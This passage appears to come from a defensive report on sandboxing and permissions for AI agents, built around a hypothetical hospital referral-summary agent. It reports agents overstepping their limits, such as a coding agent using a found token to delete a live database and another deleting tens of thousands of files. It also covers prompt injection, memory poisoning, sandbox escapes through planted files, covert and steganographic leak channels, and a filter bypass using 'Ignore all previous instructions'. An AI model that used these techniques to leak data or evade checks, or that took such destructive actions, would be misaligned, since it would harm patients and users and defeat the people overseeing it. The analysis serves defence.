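The agent then needs very few permissions.

| Resource | Permission for one job | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Read this letter | Follow instructions hidden in it |
| Patient records | Read the current patient's record | Misrepresent that patient's history |
| Patient search | None | Nothing |
| Summary folder | Create one plain document | Write a false summary |
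| Prescriptions, contact details, messages | None | Nothing |

With read-only access, an agent that misunderstands a letter can't delete an allergy from the record or change a dose, so the consultant still has an accurate source to check. Anthropic notes that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. The hospital might also want to hide psychiatric notes from an agent summarising a knee referral. That protects privacy, but the notes may include a drug that matters before surgery, so a clinician should decide which parts of the record each kind of referral needs.

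Cowork offers read-only access to a folder, read-write access, and read-write access without deletion. The no-delete setting would stop the agent from removing earlier summaries, but the hospital should check whether it also prevents overwriting, because replacing a summary with an empty page does as much damage as deleting it. It would be safer to let the agent create one new file and have the supervisor store it where later jobs can't change it.

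Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a forbidden folder. The software has to follow the link before it checks the path. Otherwise, it approves the link's own location and then opens whatever the link points to.

Rules about operations and values are more dependable than rules that search for particular text. One agent IBM tested, which helped programmers fix reported bugs, could run only commands on an approved list. Its developers had banned one option of the file-finding command `find` that runs other programs, but had missed another. The text editor `sed`, also on the list, could run commands too. Eykholt and colleagues used these gaps to take control of the container, which had access to stored copies of other customers' code.

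Saboo and Dong's demonstration has a similar weakness. Its input filter blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but as printed it would let through their own example attack, which begins "Ignore all previous instructions". The refund check looks for the text "149.00" anywhere in the database command, so a command could set a refund of $10,000, mention 149.00 elsewhere and still pass. This is only demonstration code, but a real control should extract the refund amount and compare it with the order price.

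Permissions can also shrink during a job. Silverlock calls this a trust ratchet and illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment company's report with a firm's ledgers each night. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read two ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. The report is confidential, so the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has closed the routes to the payment company. The agent later finds a note in a ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to do so, but it no longer has permission to contact the support desk.

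The hospital example is an untested design. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet will also refuse harmless actions. The supervisor could let the agent read a public drug guide through an internal service, then close that service before releasing the patient's record. But the agent would have to look up drugs before knowing the patient's history, so a local copy of the guide inside the virtual machine would probably work better.

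Silverlock's agent can also post only a status and a few totals, with no free text, which leaves very little room for a hidden message or a misleading claim. A referral summary, however, has to be free text, and the consultant will act on it. The agent writing it needs permission to read the record and write the summary, so narrower permissions can't remove the risk that it misuses either one.

Administrators will sometimes get the template wrong. Li and colleagues concede that checking an agent's actions against a list of permitted behaviour is only as good as the list. Users of their system can write the list themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. A model's draft could save the hospital time, but someone who knows the record system should review it.

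Silverlock proposes using the activity log to revise templates. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If jobs repeatedly fail because the same request is refused, it may suggest adding the missing permission. A person decides whether to make each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency. Changes apply only to future jobs.

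The supervisor must also keep different users' permissions apart. Silverlock gives the example of a shared agent that summarises a document only Alice may read, then answers a question from Bob. He says he knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end. He also cites CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark of simulated office tasks, which found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The hospital can avoid most of the problem by running a separate job for each patient and consultant and keeping nothing in the agent's memory between jobs.

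### Human approval as a permission

The hospital could have someone approve each request instead of fixing permissions in advance. Anthropic's coding agent originally worked this way, reading files freely but asking for approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Its users approved about 93% of requests.

That figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. The decline in attention that Anthropic observed is better evidence of a problem, though Anthropic gives no figure for it. Silverlock calls an approval that people always grant "a ritual", and compares the effect to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the messages.

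Anthropic then added a sandbox that let the agent write inside its working folder but blocked network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Most of the earlier prompts were evidently about actions that a fixed boundary could allow or block without asking the user. Anthropic doesn't report an approval rate for the remaining prompts, so the result doesn't show whether users read them more carefully.

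Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. This requires someone who understands the work to be watching the screen, but the referral agent may process letters overnight. Anthropic's approval classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses too many overreaching ones to replace fixed permissions.

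Even an attentive person can approve something dangerous if the danger isn't visible. IBM tested a bug-fixing agent that a programmer started by adding a tag to a bug report. The agent's developers argued that adding the tag meant consenting to everything the agent did next. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the programmer saw blank space while the model received the full instructions. They concluded that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary". A clerk approving a scanned referral letter could miss faint text in the same way, so anyone who has to judge a letter should see the plain text that the model will receive.

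Code can also run before the user has approved anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws of this kind in Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the agent read a project's settings file at startup, and a command that an attacker had put in the file ran before the prompt to trust the folder appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the agent wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

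Approving a request can weaken the boundary. Anthropic's coding agent has a process outside the sandbox that can run a command without restrictions, and a tired user may allow this with one click. Cowork's original design had no component that could grant an exception. The hospital should likewise let nobody widen a job's permissions while it is running. If a referral needs more access, staff can stop the job and authorise a new one with a clean virtual machine.

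Silverlock would require human judgement only for template changes and for high-risk actions that already fall within a job's limits. In the hospital, the record system's administrator and a senior clinician could approve each new template, perhaps a few times a year. A clerk could resolve doubtful patient matches, such as two people with the same name and date of birth. These decisions would be rare enough for people to give them proper attention, and the clerk could phone the family doctor before choosing.

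## How information can leave without a network connection

Even with one local connection and permission to read only one record, the referral agent can still reveal something about the patient through the summary it produces, the time it takes to write it and any effect it has on the vendor's invoice. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) analysed the same problem on the shared computers of the time.

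### The confinement problem

Lampson's customer wants to use someone else's program, which he calls a service, without letting any of the input reach the program's owner. Here, the hospital is the customer and the vendor's agent is the service. Lampson assumed that the customer could already stop the service from reading anything beyond its input. The service could still do its job badly or leak the input. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, but a leak generally leaves none. The hospital can find a missing allergy by comparing a summary with the record, but this won't show whether the vendor has learned the diagnosis.

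Confinement restricts how a program runs, whatever its code contains, so the hospital could in principle confine an agent it has never inspected. Lampson didn't promise that the program would still work under the restrictions.

He began by assuming that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could store the customer's data and pass it to its owner the next time the owner ran it. An agent that restores old conversations or notes breaks this condition. Starting a fresh virtual machine for each letter satisfies it if the agent's notes aren't stored anywhere outside the machine.

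The simplest rule is total isolation, under which the program can't call any other program. This would prevent leaks, but Lampson called it quite impractical. Opening a file requires a call to the operating system, so the referral agent couldn't read a letter.

His second rule, transitivity, allows calls to other programs as long as each of them is either trusted or confined. The hospital can apply this rule to everything the agent uses. The local model server receives text from every job, so the hospital must either trust it not to pass anything on or confine it too, for example by giving it no route out and clearing its stored text between jobs. The supervisor has to communicate with the rest of the hospital, so the hospital can't confine it and has to trust it.

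Masking lets the customer determine what the program puts into the channels that must stay open. Lampson's example is the bill, which the service's owner must receive and which the service can use to encode data. He estimated that restricting the bill's format would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A modern vendor might charge by the token, and an agent could then signal by writing slightly more or less than it needed to. If the agent could set the monthly total to any value from 0 to 65,535 tokens, the invoice could carry 16 bits.

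Lampson's solution is to have the customer calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, as companies do with purchase orders. The hospital does this if it pays per letter, since the agent can't change how many letters arrive.

The last rule, enforcement, requires the operating system to make the program's side effects match what the customer specified. It might slow the program down or add extra disk reads to hide the real ones. Lampson warned that this could add a lot of overhead. A customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how fast data can leak instead.

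He sorted the channels into three kinds, which the table matches to the referral agent.

| Channel | Lampson's example | For the referral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: one program writes something that another can read | A temporary file the owner can open | A shared folder, or stored text on the model server |
| Legitimate: an output the program has to produce | The bill | The summary, or an invoice based on tokens |
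| Covert: a side effect that nobody intended as communication | The program's effect on system load | The length of a job, or the load on a shared processor |

The rules work only for channels that someone has identified. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he described his own examples as all he could think of. A hospital server running a modern operating system, a hypervisor and a language model is far more complex than the machines he had in mind, so its administrators should expect their list of channels to be incomplete.

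### Noninterference

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter condition called noninterference. A system satisfies it if an outsider would observe exactly the same thing whatever the secret data had been. As a formula, for every public input $p$ and every pair of possible secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$O(p, s_1) = O(p, s_2)$

Here $O$ is everything the outsider can observe. If that includes how long the system takes, the condition also rules out timing leaks.

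To check for noninterference, the hospital could imagine removing the penicillin allergy from a patient's record and ask what would change for each person or company outside. The vendor receives only a bill for the number of letters, and that bill would stay the same, so the arrangement can come close to noninterference with respect to the vendor.

The summary has to depend on what the record contains, though, or it would be useless to the consultant. This violates the condition only when the summary, or something based on it, reaches people who aren't allowed to read the whole record, for example in a reply to the family doctor or a table of monthly statistics. Even a password prompt violates the condition, since rejecting a guess reveals that the password is something else. The few products that meet the condition seem to be about as simple as switches and one-way filters.

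The hospital therefore can't require that an agent's results reveal nothing, so it has to decide how much each recipient may learn and about whom.

### What a summary can carry

The simplest way to leak information through a result is to include it as plain text. An agent that had obtained another patient's history could paste it at the end of a summary, and a secretary might forward the document without reading that far. A careful reader would detect the leak, and so would a program that searches for other patients' names and numbers.

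A message hidden in the choice of words is harder to find. Suppose a one-page summary has 100 places where two wordings would work equally well, such as "reports pain" and "complains of pain". By choosing between them according to a code, the agent could hide 100 bits in a summary that is accurate and reads normally. Three such summaries could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The vendor would still need to obtain the summaries, which could happen if the hospital attached them to a complaint about quality. This risk is a good reason to use invented patients in support files.

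A fixed format limits how much information an agent can leak, however inventive the agent is. A form that offers four levels of urgency, 32 specialties and nine yes-or-no questions about risks can be filled in 65,536 ways, so it can carry at most 16 bits. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, can carry up to 24,000 bits. The consultant needs the free text, but most other recipients don't. The hospital could keep the summary inside and send only the form to recipients such as the office that books appointments.

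A one-page limit on free text stops the agent from copying out a long record, but leaves plenty of room for a diagnosis or a key. The supervisor can also standardize each summary by removing hidden formatting, unusual characters and file metadata. This removes several ways to hide information without changing the summary's meaning. The agent could still hide information in its choice of words. A second program could reduce this only by rewriting the text, which risks changing something medically important.

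Human reviewers are best at catching content that is visibly out of place, such as a stranger's name or a block of meaningless characters. They have almost no chance of spotting a code hidden in ordinary wording. Automatic searches for known secrets can also fail because an agent can encode a secret first, as Anthropic's coding agent did with the AWS credentials in the February 2026 exercise.

### Files that other software opens and runs

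An agent without an internet connection can also leak data through a result that causes a program outside the sandbox to send a network request. Suppose the agent writes its summary as a word-processor document that links to a picture on an outside website. When the consultant opens the document on an office computer with internet access, the word processor may request the picture from an address that contains patient data.

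This problem arises constantly with coding agents because their output is software. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running coding agents in microVMs, treats the return of finished work as a separate security risk. The agent can use this step to change files that nobody reviewed, including the instructions an automated build system follows the next time someone uploads the code. That build system often has a network connection and credentials.

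*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to get past the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could do this without breaking the sandbox itself, by writing something that trusted software outside would later run, load or accept as safe. In Cursor, for example, the agent could alter a copy of the Python interpreter (the program that runs Python code) kept in the project folder, which an extension outside the sandbox later ran while checking which interpreters were available. In Antigravity, the agent wrote a file of editor tasks, which the host later ran.

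Docker's background service runs with high privileges on many programmers' computers. Another finding was that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach it from inside their restrictions and have it do work they weren't allowed to do themselves. Lampson's transitivity rule forbids this, because any service a confined program calls must be either confined itself or trusted not to help the program leak information, and Docker's service was neither.

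According to Cohen and colleagues, the companies fixed five of the seven flaws. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because it judged them difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of handoff and so benefits from such findings. The fixes are good evidence that most of the flaws were real, but neither the fixes nor the findings show how often attackers exploit the flaws.

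*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested the same weakness more systematically. A sandbox around the agent's commands stopped 18 of the attacks. However, all eight attacks that handed over a planted file succeeded when a developer later ran the file outside the sandbox. The sandbox could not stop them because the code was then running on the developer's own computer with the developer's permissions.

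The system proposed in the paper requires approval before the agent can write such a file. NVIDIA's red team wants a stricter rule for configuration files, under which the agent cannot change them even with the user's approval and a person has to make any change by hand. The stricter rule is better for the hospital, since an agent that summarises letters has no reason to edit configuration files.

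These files deserve special protection because they can do more than start programs. The red team notes that an altered address in the settings of Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, can redirect sensitive data to an attacker. A malicious settings file in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. In separate guidance, NVIDIA warns that an agent can do all of this without a command line if it has permission to write a file that another program will execute.

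A list of forbidden file names is an unreliable defence. Cursor's rules covered Git's data only under its usual folder name, and Cohen and colleagues got past them because Git can keep that data under a different name. The hospital can avoid the problem by permitting one kind of output and refusing everything else. If the supervisor creates each summary file from plain text the agent supplies, the agent never chooses the file's name, type or location.

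Plain text is safe only if every program that handles it treats it as text. Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, argues in an SC Media commentary that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. In the hospital, that might mean the record viewer, backup software, search index and email system. It could also include another language model, which instructions in a summary could mislead just as a hostile letter misleads the referral agent. Before the agent goes live, administrators could put a harmless test file in the summary folder and record which programs open it.

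The hospital also needs to be able to trace a file that caused trouble. Tracekit Box lets nothing out of the virtual machine without a signed decision by the host. According to the paper, ordinary sandboxes leave little evidence of what went out, and the operator keeps this evidence in a log on the same machine. A signature on each exported file would show which rule or person let it through, but not that the file was harmless.

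### Timing and shared hardware

Even when an agent's results are controlled, its side effects can still leak information. The US Defense Department first published the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers, in 1983. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as one that a program can use to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. This definition includes storage channels, whereas Lampson used the term only for side effects such as system load.

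In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, even if nobody thinks of it as storage. Lampson described a system that refuses to open a file for reading while another program is writing to it. A program can then signal a single bit by holding a file open or closing it, without writing any data. He suggested giving the confined program its own copy, so that no other program can tell whether it is reading. The hospital's supervisor can do the same by sending the agent a copy of the record and closing the original immediately.

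A program can send information through a timing channel by changing how fast another program runs. Two virtual machines on the same server normally share its processor, memory and disks, so a busy one may slightly slow the other. Two jobs that use the same model server can also affect each other's waiting times. Abdollahi and colleagues say that even with Airlock, an agent working with a compromised host could leak information through performance counters, competition for shared hardware, or the values it sends when it accesses certain virtual device settings.

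A covert channel also needs a receiver, a program that can observe the effect and pass on the message. For the hospital, the most plausible receiver is another product from the same vendor on the same server, such as a licensing service with an internet connection. The hospital can prevent this by putting any software that can connect to outside networks on separate servers from the agent. If each summary triggers a notification to another organisation, an outside observer might also learn something from the timing. The supervisor could release summaries once an hour, which would hide most of the timing, and the delay would matter little for a referral that will wait days for an appointment.

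Other activity on the server makes the signal noisy. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that sending a single bit may take considerable processing, and that a noisy channel needs error-correcting codes to be reliable. Noise slows the channel but doesn't close it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect on performance isn't zero.

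Removing a shared resource closes the channel that depends on it. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives the example of programs that draw memory from a common pool, where each program's demands affect how much the others can get. Giving each program a fixed share closes that channel. Running the agent on a separate physical server applies the same idea to the processor, memory and disks together. In both cases, hardware sits idle when the program or agent it is reserved for doesn't need it.

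Even separate computers may not be completely isolated. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* includes a class of channels that cross an air gap. These channels also require a compromised machine on the receiving side, so they seem less urgent than checking which programs open the summary files, if a hospital hasn't yet done that.

Gligor supports that order of priorities. He argues that it makes no sense to ask how a program might release data covertly if the policy can't stop it from doing so through ordinary files and messages. For example, an agent that can send data by email doesn't need to leak it by manipulating processor timing.

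### How much a slow channel can carry

The Orange Book's guideline rates covert channels by their bandwidth in bits per second. It classes anything above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the period ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak information as fast as a common device prints it can hardly be called secure. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, since removing them can be costly and can slow the system for legitimate users. It also calls for a way to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, where possible.

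These thresholds reflect the equipment and costs of the time, and they are the same for a long archive as for a short password. The size of the secret matters, however, because it determines how long a leak takes. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits, would take about 250 years.

| Data | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
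|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's diagnosis (30 bits) | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Text of one record (10 kilobytes) | 9 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Archive (1 gigabyte) | 2,500 years | 250 years | 2.5 years |

The 30-bit figure for a diagnosis assumes about 20 bits to identify one patient among a million and 10 to identify one condition among a thousand. All the times assume that the channel runs continuously without errors, so a real leak through a single channel would usually take longer. An agent using several channels at once would need less time.

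A limit of 1 bit per second therefore protects bulk data such as the hospital's scans or its whole collection of records very well. It gives almost no protection to a short secret whose value doesn't depend on how much else escapes, such as a key, a password or the fact that a particular politician has cancer. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and those that fail only if information escapes at a high, continuous rate. It also challenges the traditional use of Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, to measure covert channels. For a key, the time it would take the whole key to escape is a more useful measure.

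The length of the job also limits how much an agent can leak. If a letter takes about 90 seconds, as the tasks in the Airlock tests did on average, a channel of 1 bit per second can carry at most 90 bits before the supervisor deletes the virtual machine. That is too little for a key or the text of a record. The next job can't continue where the last one stopped, because the agent is memoryless and has a different patient's record. But 90 bits are enough for a diagnosis, and a thousand letters could reveal a thousand diagnoses. Short jobs and narrow permissions therefore prevent the agent from accumulating a large secret, but it can still leak a small one that it needs for the current job.

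Credentials are easier to protect than diagnoses because the hospital can change them, whereas a diagnosis stays sensitive for the rest of the patient's life. If an agent must hold a token itself, the hospital can set the token to expire before all of it could leak. A channel limited to one bit every ten seconds carries 60 bits in ten minutes, so a 256-bit token that lasts ten minutes would expire before a quarter of it had leaked. A permanent password of the same length could leak in full in about 43 minutes.

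## Harm the agent can do without escaping

Even if the hospital has closed every leak it can find and the sandbox has no flaws, the referral agent can still read a letter and a record and write a summary that a consultant will act on. It can do harm this way by making a mistake or by following an attacker's instructions.

### Damaged and deleted data

So far the agent can't change records. The hospital might later want it to keep each patient's medicine list up to date, which would mean editing the same document every time a letter arrived. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well documents survive this kind of repeated editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the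 files. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so any difference between the final document and the original is damage.

The three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average after 20 edits, but only 3–6% after the first two, so a short trial would have made them look much safer than they were. Four models did slightly worse when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly.

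Each edit started from the errors the earlier ones had left, and the same would happen to a list of medicines that the agent rewrote with every letter. The 25% figure isn't a forecast for such a list, because the edits were deliberately demanding and the tools basic. The hospital can avoid most of these accumulated errors by having the agent propose one change at a time, such as adding a drug. After a pharmacist approved the change, the record system would apply it and leave the rest of the list alone.

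Deletion is faster and easier to notice. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The cloud company Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The token was valid, so Railway's servers carried out the request as they would have for any script.

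That agent had internet access, but an isolated agent could do the same to any internal system that accepts its credentials. A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion. This one covered the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. A delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, but it erased them immediately when a program sent the request. Railway has since added the same delay for requests from programs.

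PocketOS's founder said the deletion also destroyed the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the customer's data.

Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose coding agent was clearing out a test folder. The agent followed links in the folder to the developer's working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the copies stored in the project's local version history. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but it matches Anthropic's warning about links that lead out of a permitted folder.

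The hospital should therefore take a snapshot before each job that can change data, and store it where the agent's credentials don't work. It should also practise restoring snapshots. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish production that lost a finished season. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The backup system had also failed, and the team had to cut the season again from raw footage.

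Snapshots work less well when corruption goes unnoticed. If a wrong dose enters the list in March and a pharmacist notices it in June, restoring the March snapshot would also discard three months of correct changes. A history of individual changes would let staff reverse only the bad one.

### Wrong summaries

Read-only access protects the record, but an agent's summary of it can still be wrong. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. An AI tool called Annie had produced a summary for his medical record that listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, although he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also gave the address of a nonexistent "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

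A health service representative told Nolan that a staff member had spotted and corrected the mistake, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called it a one-off human error. Better software could have made this error less likely, for example by discarding the original as soon as the reviewer changed it.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that measured how common such mistakes are. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If the hospital's agent did no better and its errors were independent, about one in eight 20-sentence summaries would contain an invention that could affect diagnosis or care.

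Doctors' own summaries aren't perfect either. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of AI and doctors' summaries from a Dutch hospital. The reviewers, who didn't know whether AI or a doctor had written each summary, found the AI versions about as correct but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'.

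Omissions also seem to be the larger problem in everyday use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries. The comments were mostly positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. A consultant who knows the patient may question an invented diagnosis, but a reviewer has to go back to the record to find one that was left out.

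Suppliers' assurances and official approval are weak substitutes for this checking. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of 20 AI note-taking systems approved for use in Ontario invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objects that the auditors tested 2024-era systems, and says serious deployments assume a clinician will review the notes. The age of the systems is a fair objection to the figure. But clinicians need time to review notes properly, and the London case shows that even a reviewer who finds an error may not keep it out of the record.

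Sabotage can produce the same kinds of errors, but it is harder to find by sampling. If staff compare a random 5% of summaries with the records, they will eventually get a good estimate of the agent's ordinary error rate. But the sample has a 95% chance of missing a single sabotaged summary, and a 36% chance of missing all of them if an attacker alters 20. The hospital therefore needs to check every summary for the few things that would do most harm if wrong, such as allergies and current medicines. The check should compare the summary with the record itself, because a second language model that reads the same letter may follow the same hidden instruction.

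### Code that fails after release

Suppose the hospital also uses a coding agent, running in its own sandbox, to maintain the program that matches letters to patients. The sandbox can't restrict what the agent's code does once staff install it on a live server.

In IBM's tests of a bug-fixing agent, Eykholt and colleagues considered attackers who wanted the agent to write a flawed repair. The flaw might break the project immediately, or stay dormant until other software used the code. The agent compared each bug report with the code, but often relied on the report when the two disagreed. An attacker could therefore report an invented error and tell the agent to alter its copy of the code to match. The agent then based its repair on the altered copy. It did all of this inside its workspace, where it had permission to edit files.

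At the hospital, a false report might be that the matching program crashes whenever a letter has no date of birth. The agent could "repair" this by making the program skip the date comparison for those letters. The new code would pass every test that used complete letters. Months later, a letter without a date of birth could go to another patient with the same name.

A reviewer can prevent some of this by reproducing the reported fault on an untouched copy before accepting a repair. Someone other than the agent should also write some of the tests, including tests where information is missing from the input. If the hospital keeps the old version, it can switch back quickly, but staff would still have to find and correct every mismatch the new version had made.

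### Reading more than the task needs

The PocketOS deletion began when the agent used a token that its task didn't require. Eykholt and colleagues found similar material in the container of the second product they tested, a service for building agents. The certificates and internal service addresses there could have helped an attacker reach other machines.

Isolation keeps confidential information within the organisation, but an agent can still disclose it to staff who have no reason to see it. An agent preparing a knee referral might open a neighbour's psychiatric history and include part of it in the summary, which the consultant and a secretary would then read. Restoring a backup would not undo that disclosure. The main protection is narrow permissions, fixed by the supervisor for each job. The hospital should also remove passwords, old files and unused settings from the virtual machine's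 image.

### Instructions that outlast a job

Anthropic warns that agents keep more and more information between sessions, in stored memory, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled jobs. If an attacker's instruction gets into any of these places, the agent loads it again each time it starts. Security engineers call this memory poisoning.

For example, the hospital might let the agent keep a file of local abbreviations to help it read letters. A hostile letter could get the agent to add a note saying that consultants here prefer summaries without allergies. The supervisor would delete the virtual machine after the job, but the next virtual machine would load the same file, so one letter could affect every later patient until somebody noticed.

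Clean sessions prevent this if no data carries over between them. In the agent-building service IBM tested, data survived from one container to the next, though users might have expected each to start empty. The hospital can test for leftover data by writing a harmless marker in one job and looking for it in the next. If the abbreviations are useful, staff can maintain the file and give the agent a read-only copy.

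Anthropic also expects that agents will increasingly need classifiers to inspect stored text at the start of a session. It describes a related problem in systems where one agent reads untrusted text and passes its findings to another. The second agent may trust these findings more than the original text because they came from inside the system, and so give more weight to any hidden instruction they contain. Splitting the referral job into stages could create this problem.

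To recover, the hospital has to delete the poisoned file and identify which jobs loaded it, so that clinicians can recheck the summaries those jobs produced. Staff also have to restore a version from before the hostile letter arrived, because later snapshots contain the same instruction.

### Using up computing resources

An agent can also make a system unavailable without breaking anything. If it can't match a misspelt drug name, it might search its drug guide for one variant after another. An attacker could also send a letter instructing it to repeat a long calculation. Token use varies a lot even in normal operation. In tests by Laban and colleagues, models with tools used two to five times as many input tokens as the same models without them.

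A virtual machine has a fixed share of memory and processor time, so a runaway job mostly slows itself. But the jobs share the model server, the record system and the storage for summaries. The supervisor should therefore limit each job's running time, model tokens, record requests and file size. When a job reaches a limit, the supervisor should stop it and send the letter to a person, because otherwise a sender could make an urgent referral disappear by making it difficult to process.

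### Which controls cover which harms

In the table below, "isolation" means only the sandbox and the blocked network. An empty cell means the control does little or nothing about that harm.

| Harm | Isolation | Narrower permissions | Backups and snapshots | Independent checks | Resource limits | Clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending records to an outside server | Blocks the route | Expose fewer records | | | | |
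| Damaging other programs on the host | Blocks unless the sandbox fails | | Restore files | | | |
| Damaging or deleting data the agent may edit | | Reduce what it can change | Restore most data | Find quiet changes | | |
| Wrong or sabotaged summaries | | Protect the original record | | Find some errors | | |
| Code that fails after release | | | Restore the old version | Find some flaws | | |
| Reading unneeded internal data | Keeps most of it inside | Prevent most of it | | | | |
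| Carrying instructions into later jobs | | Make stored notes read-only | Restore clean notes | Find some instructions | | Prevent most of it |
| Using up shared resources | | | | | Cap each job | |

A stronger sandbox wouldn't fill the empty cells in the table's isolation column. Even Airlock's guarantees don't cover incorrect output, misuse of authorised services or denial of service. In the table, these correspond to wrong summaries, damage through permitted requests and exhausted resources. Abdollahi and colleagues write that the guarantee "does not establish the intent of policy-permitted actions", and they didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct in their speed tests.

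### The argument from permitted actions

Containment limits which actions an agent can complete, but an allowed action can still be harmful in some circumstances. For example, an agent that is allowed to save patient summaries can write "no known drug allergies", which is correct for many patients but dangerous if the patient has a drug allergy.

The argument can be stated more exactly. Let $a$ be an action and $c$ the circumstances, including everything in the patient's record. Let $v(c)$ be the part of the circumstances that the supervisor takes into account, such as which job is running and which folder the agent wants to use. A boundary drawn in advance is a rule $P(a, v(c))$ that answers yes or no. Now take two situations, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that look the same to the supervisor:

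$v(c_1) = v(c_2)$, so $P(a, v(c_1)) = P(a, v(c_2))$

If the action does harm in $c_1$ but the job requires it in $c_2$, the rule must either permit the harm or block the work. A stronger sandbox enforces the rule more reliably but doesn't remove this tradeoff.

The natural reply is to have the supervisor take more into account and to tighten the permissions. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that catastrophic deletions are failures of tools, not of agents. Madden writes for a company that sells database tools, but the PocketOS case supports the point. Whether a volume holds live or test data is a simple fact that a rule can use, and the agent's task didn't require it to delete live data.

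Tighter permissions can even protect part of the summary. The supervisor could copy the patient's allergies and current medicines from the record and give the agent no control over that section. If the agent followed the hidden instruction about penicillin and left the allergy out of its own text, the consultant would still see it in the copied section above.

This works for information that the record stores as a list, but not for deciding which parts of 15 years of notes matter for a knee operation. A rule that could make that decision could replace the agent. One AI summary in the chart review study described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". The agent must be free to use both words, so catching the error would require a rule that could interpret the clinical notes.

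The hospital could have a program check each summary against the notes and hold back any that disagrees with them. This limits what the agent can deliver, as a tighter permission would, but it is also a form of detection. Because the program has to interpret text, it will miss some errors and stop some correct summaries, so staff will have to measure how often it is wrong.

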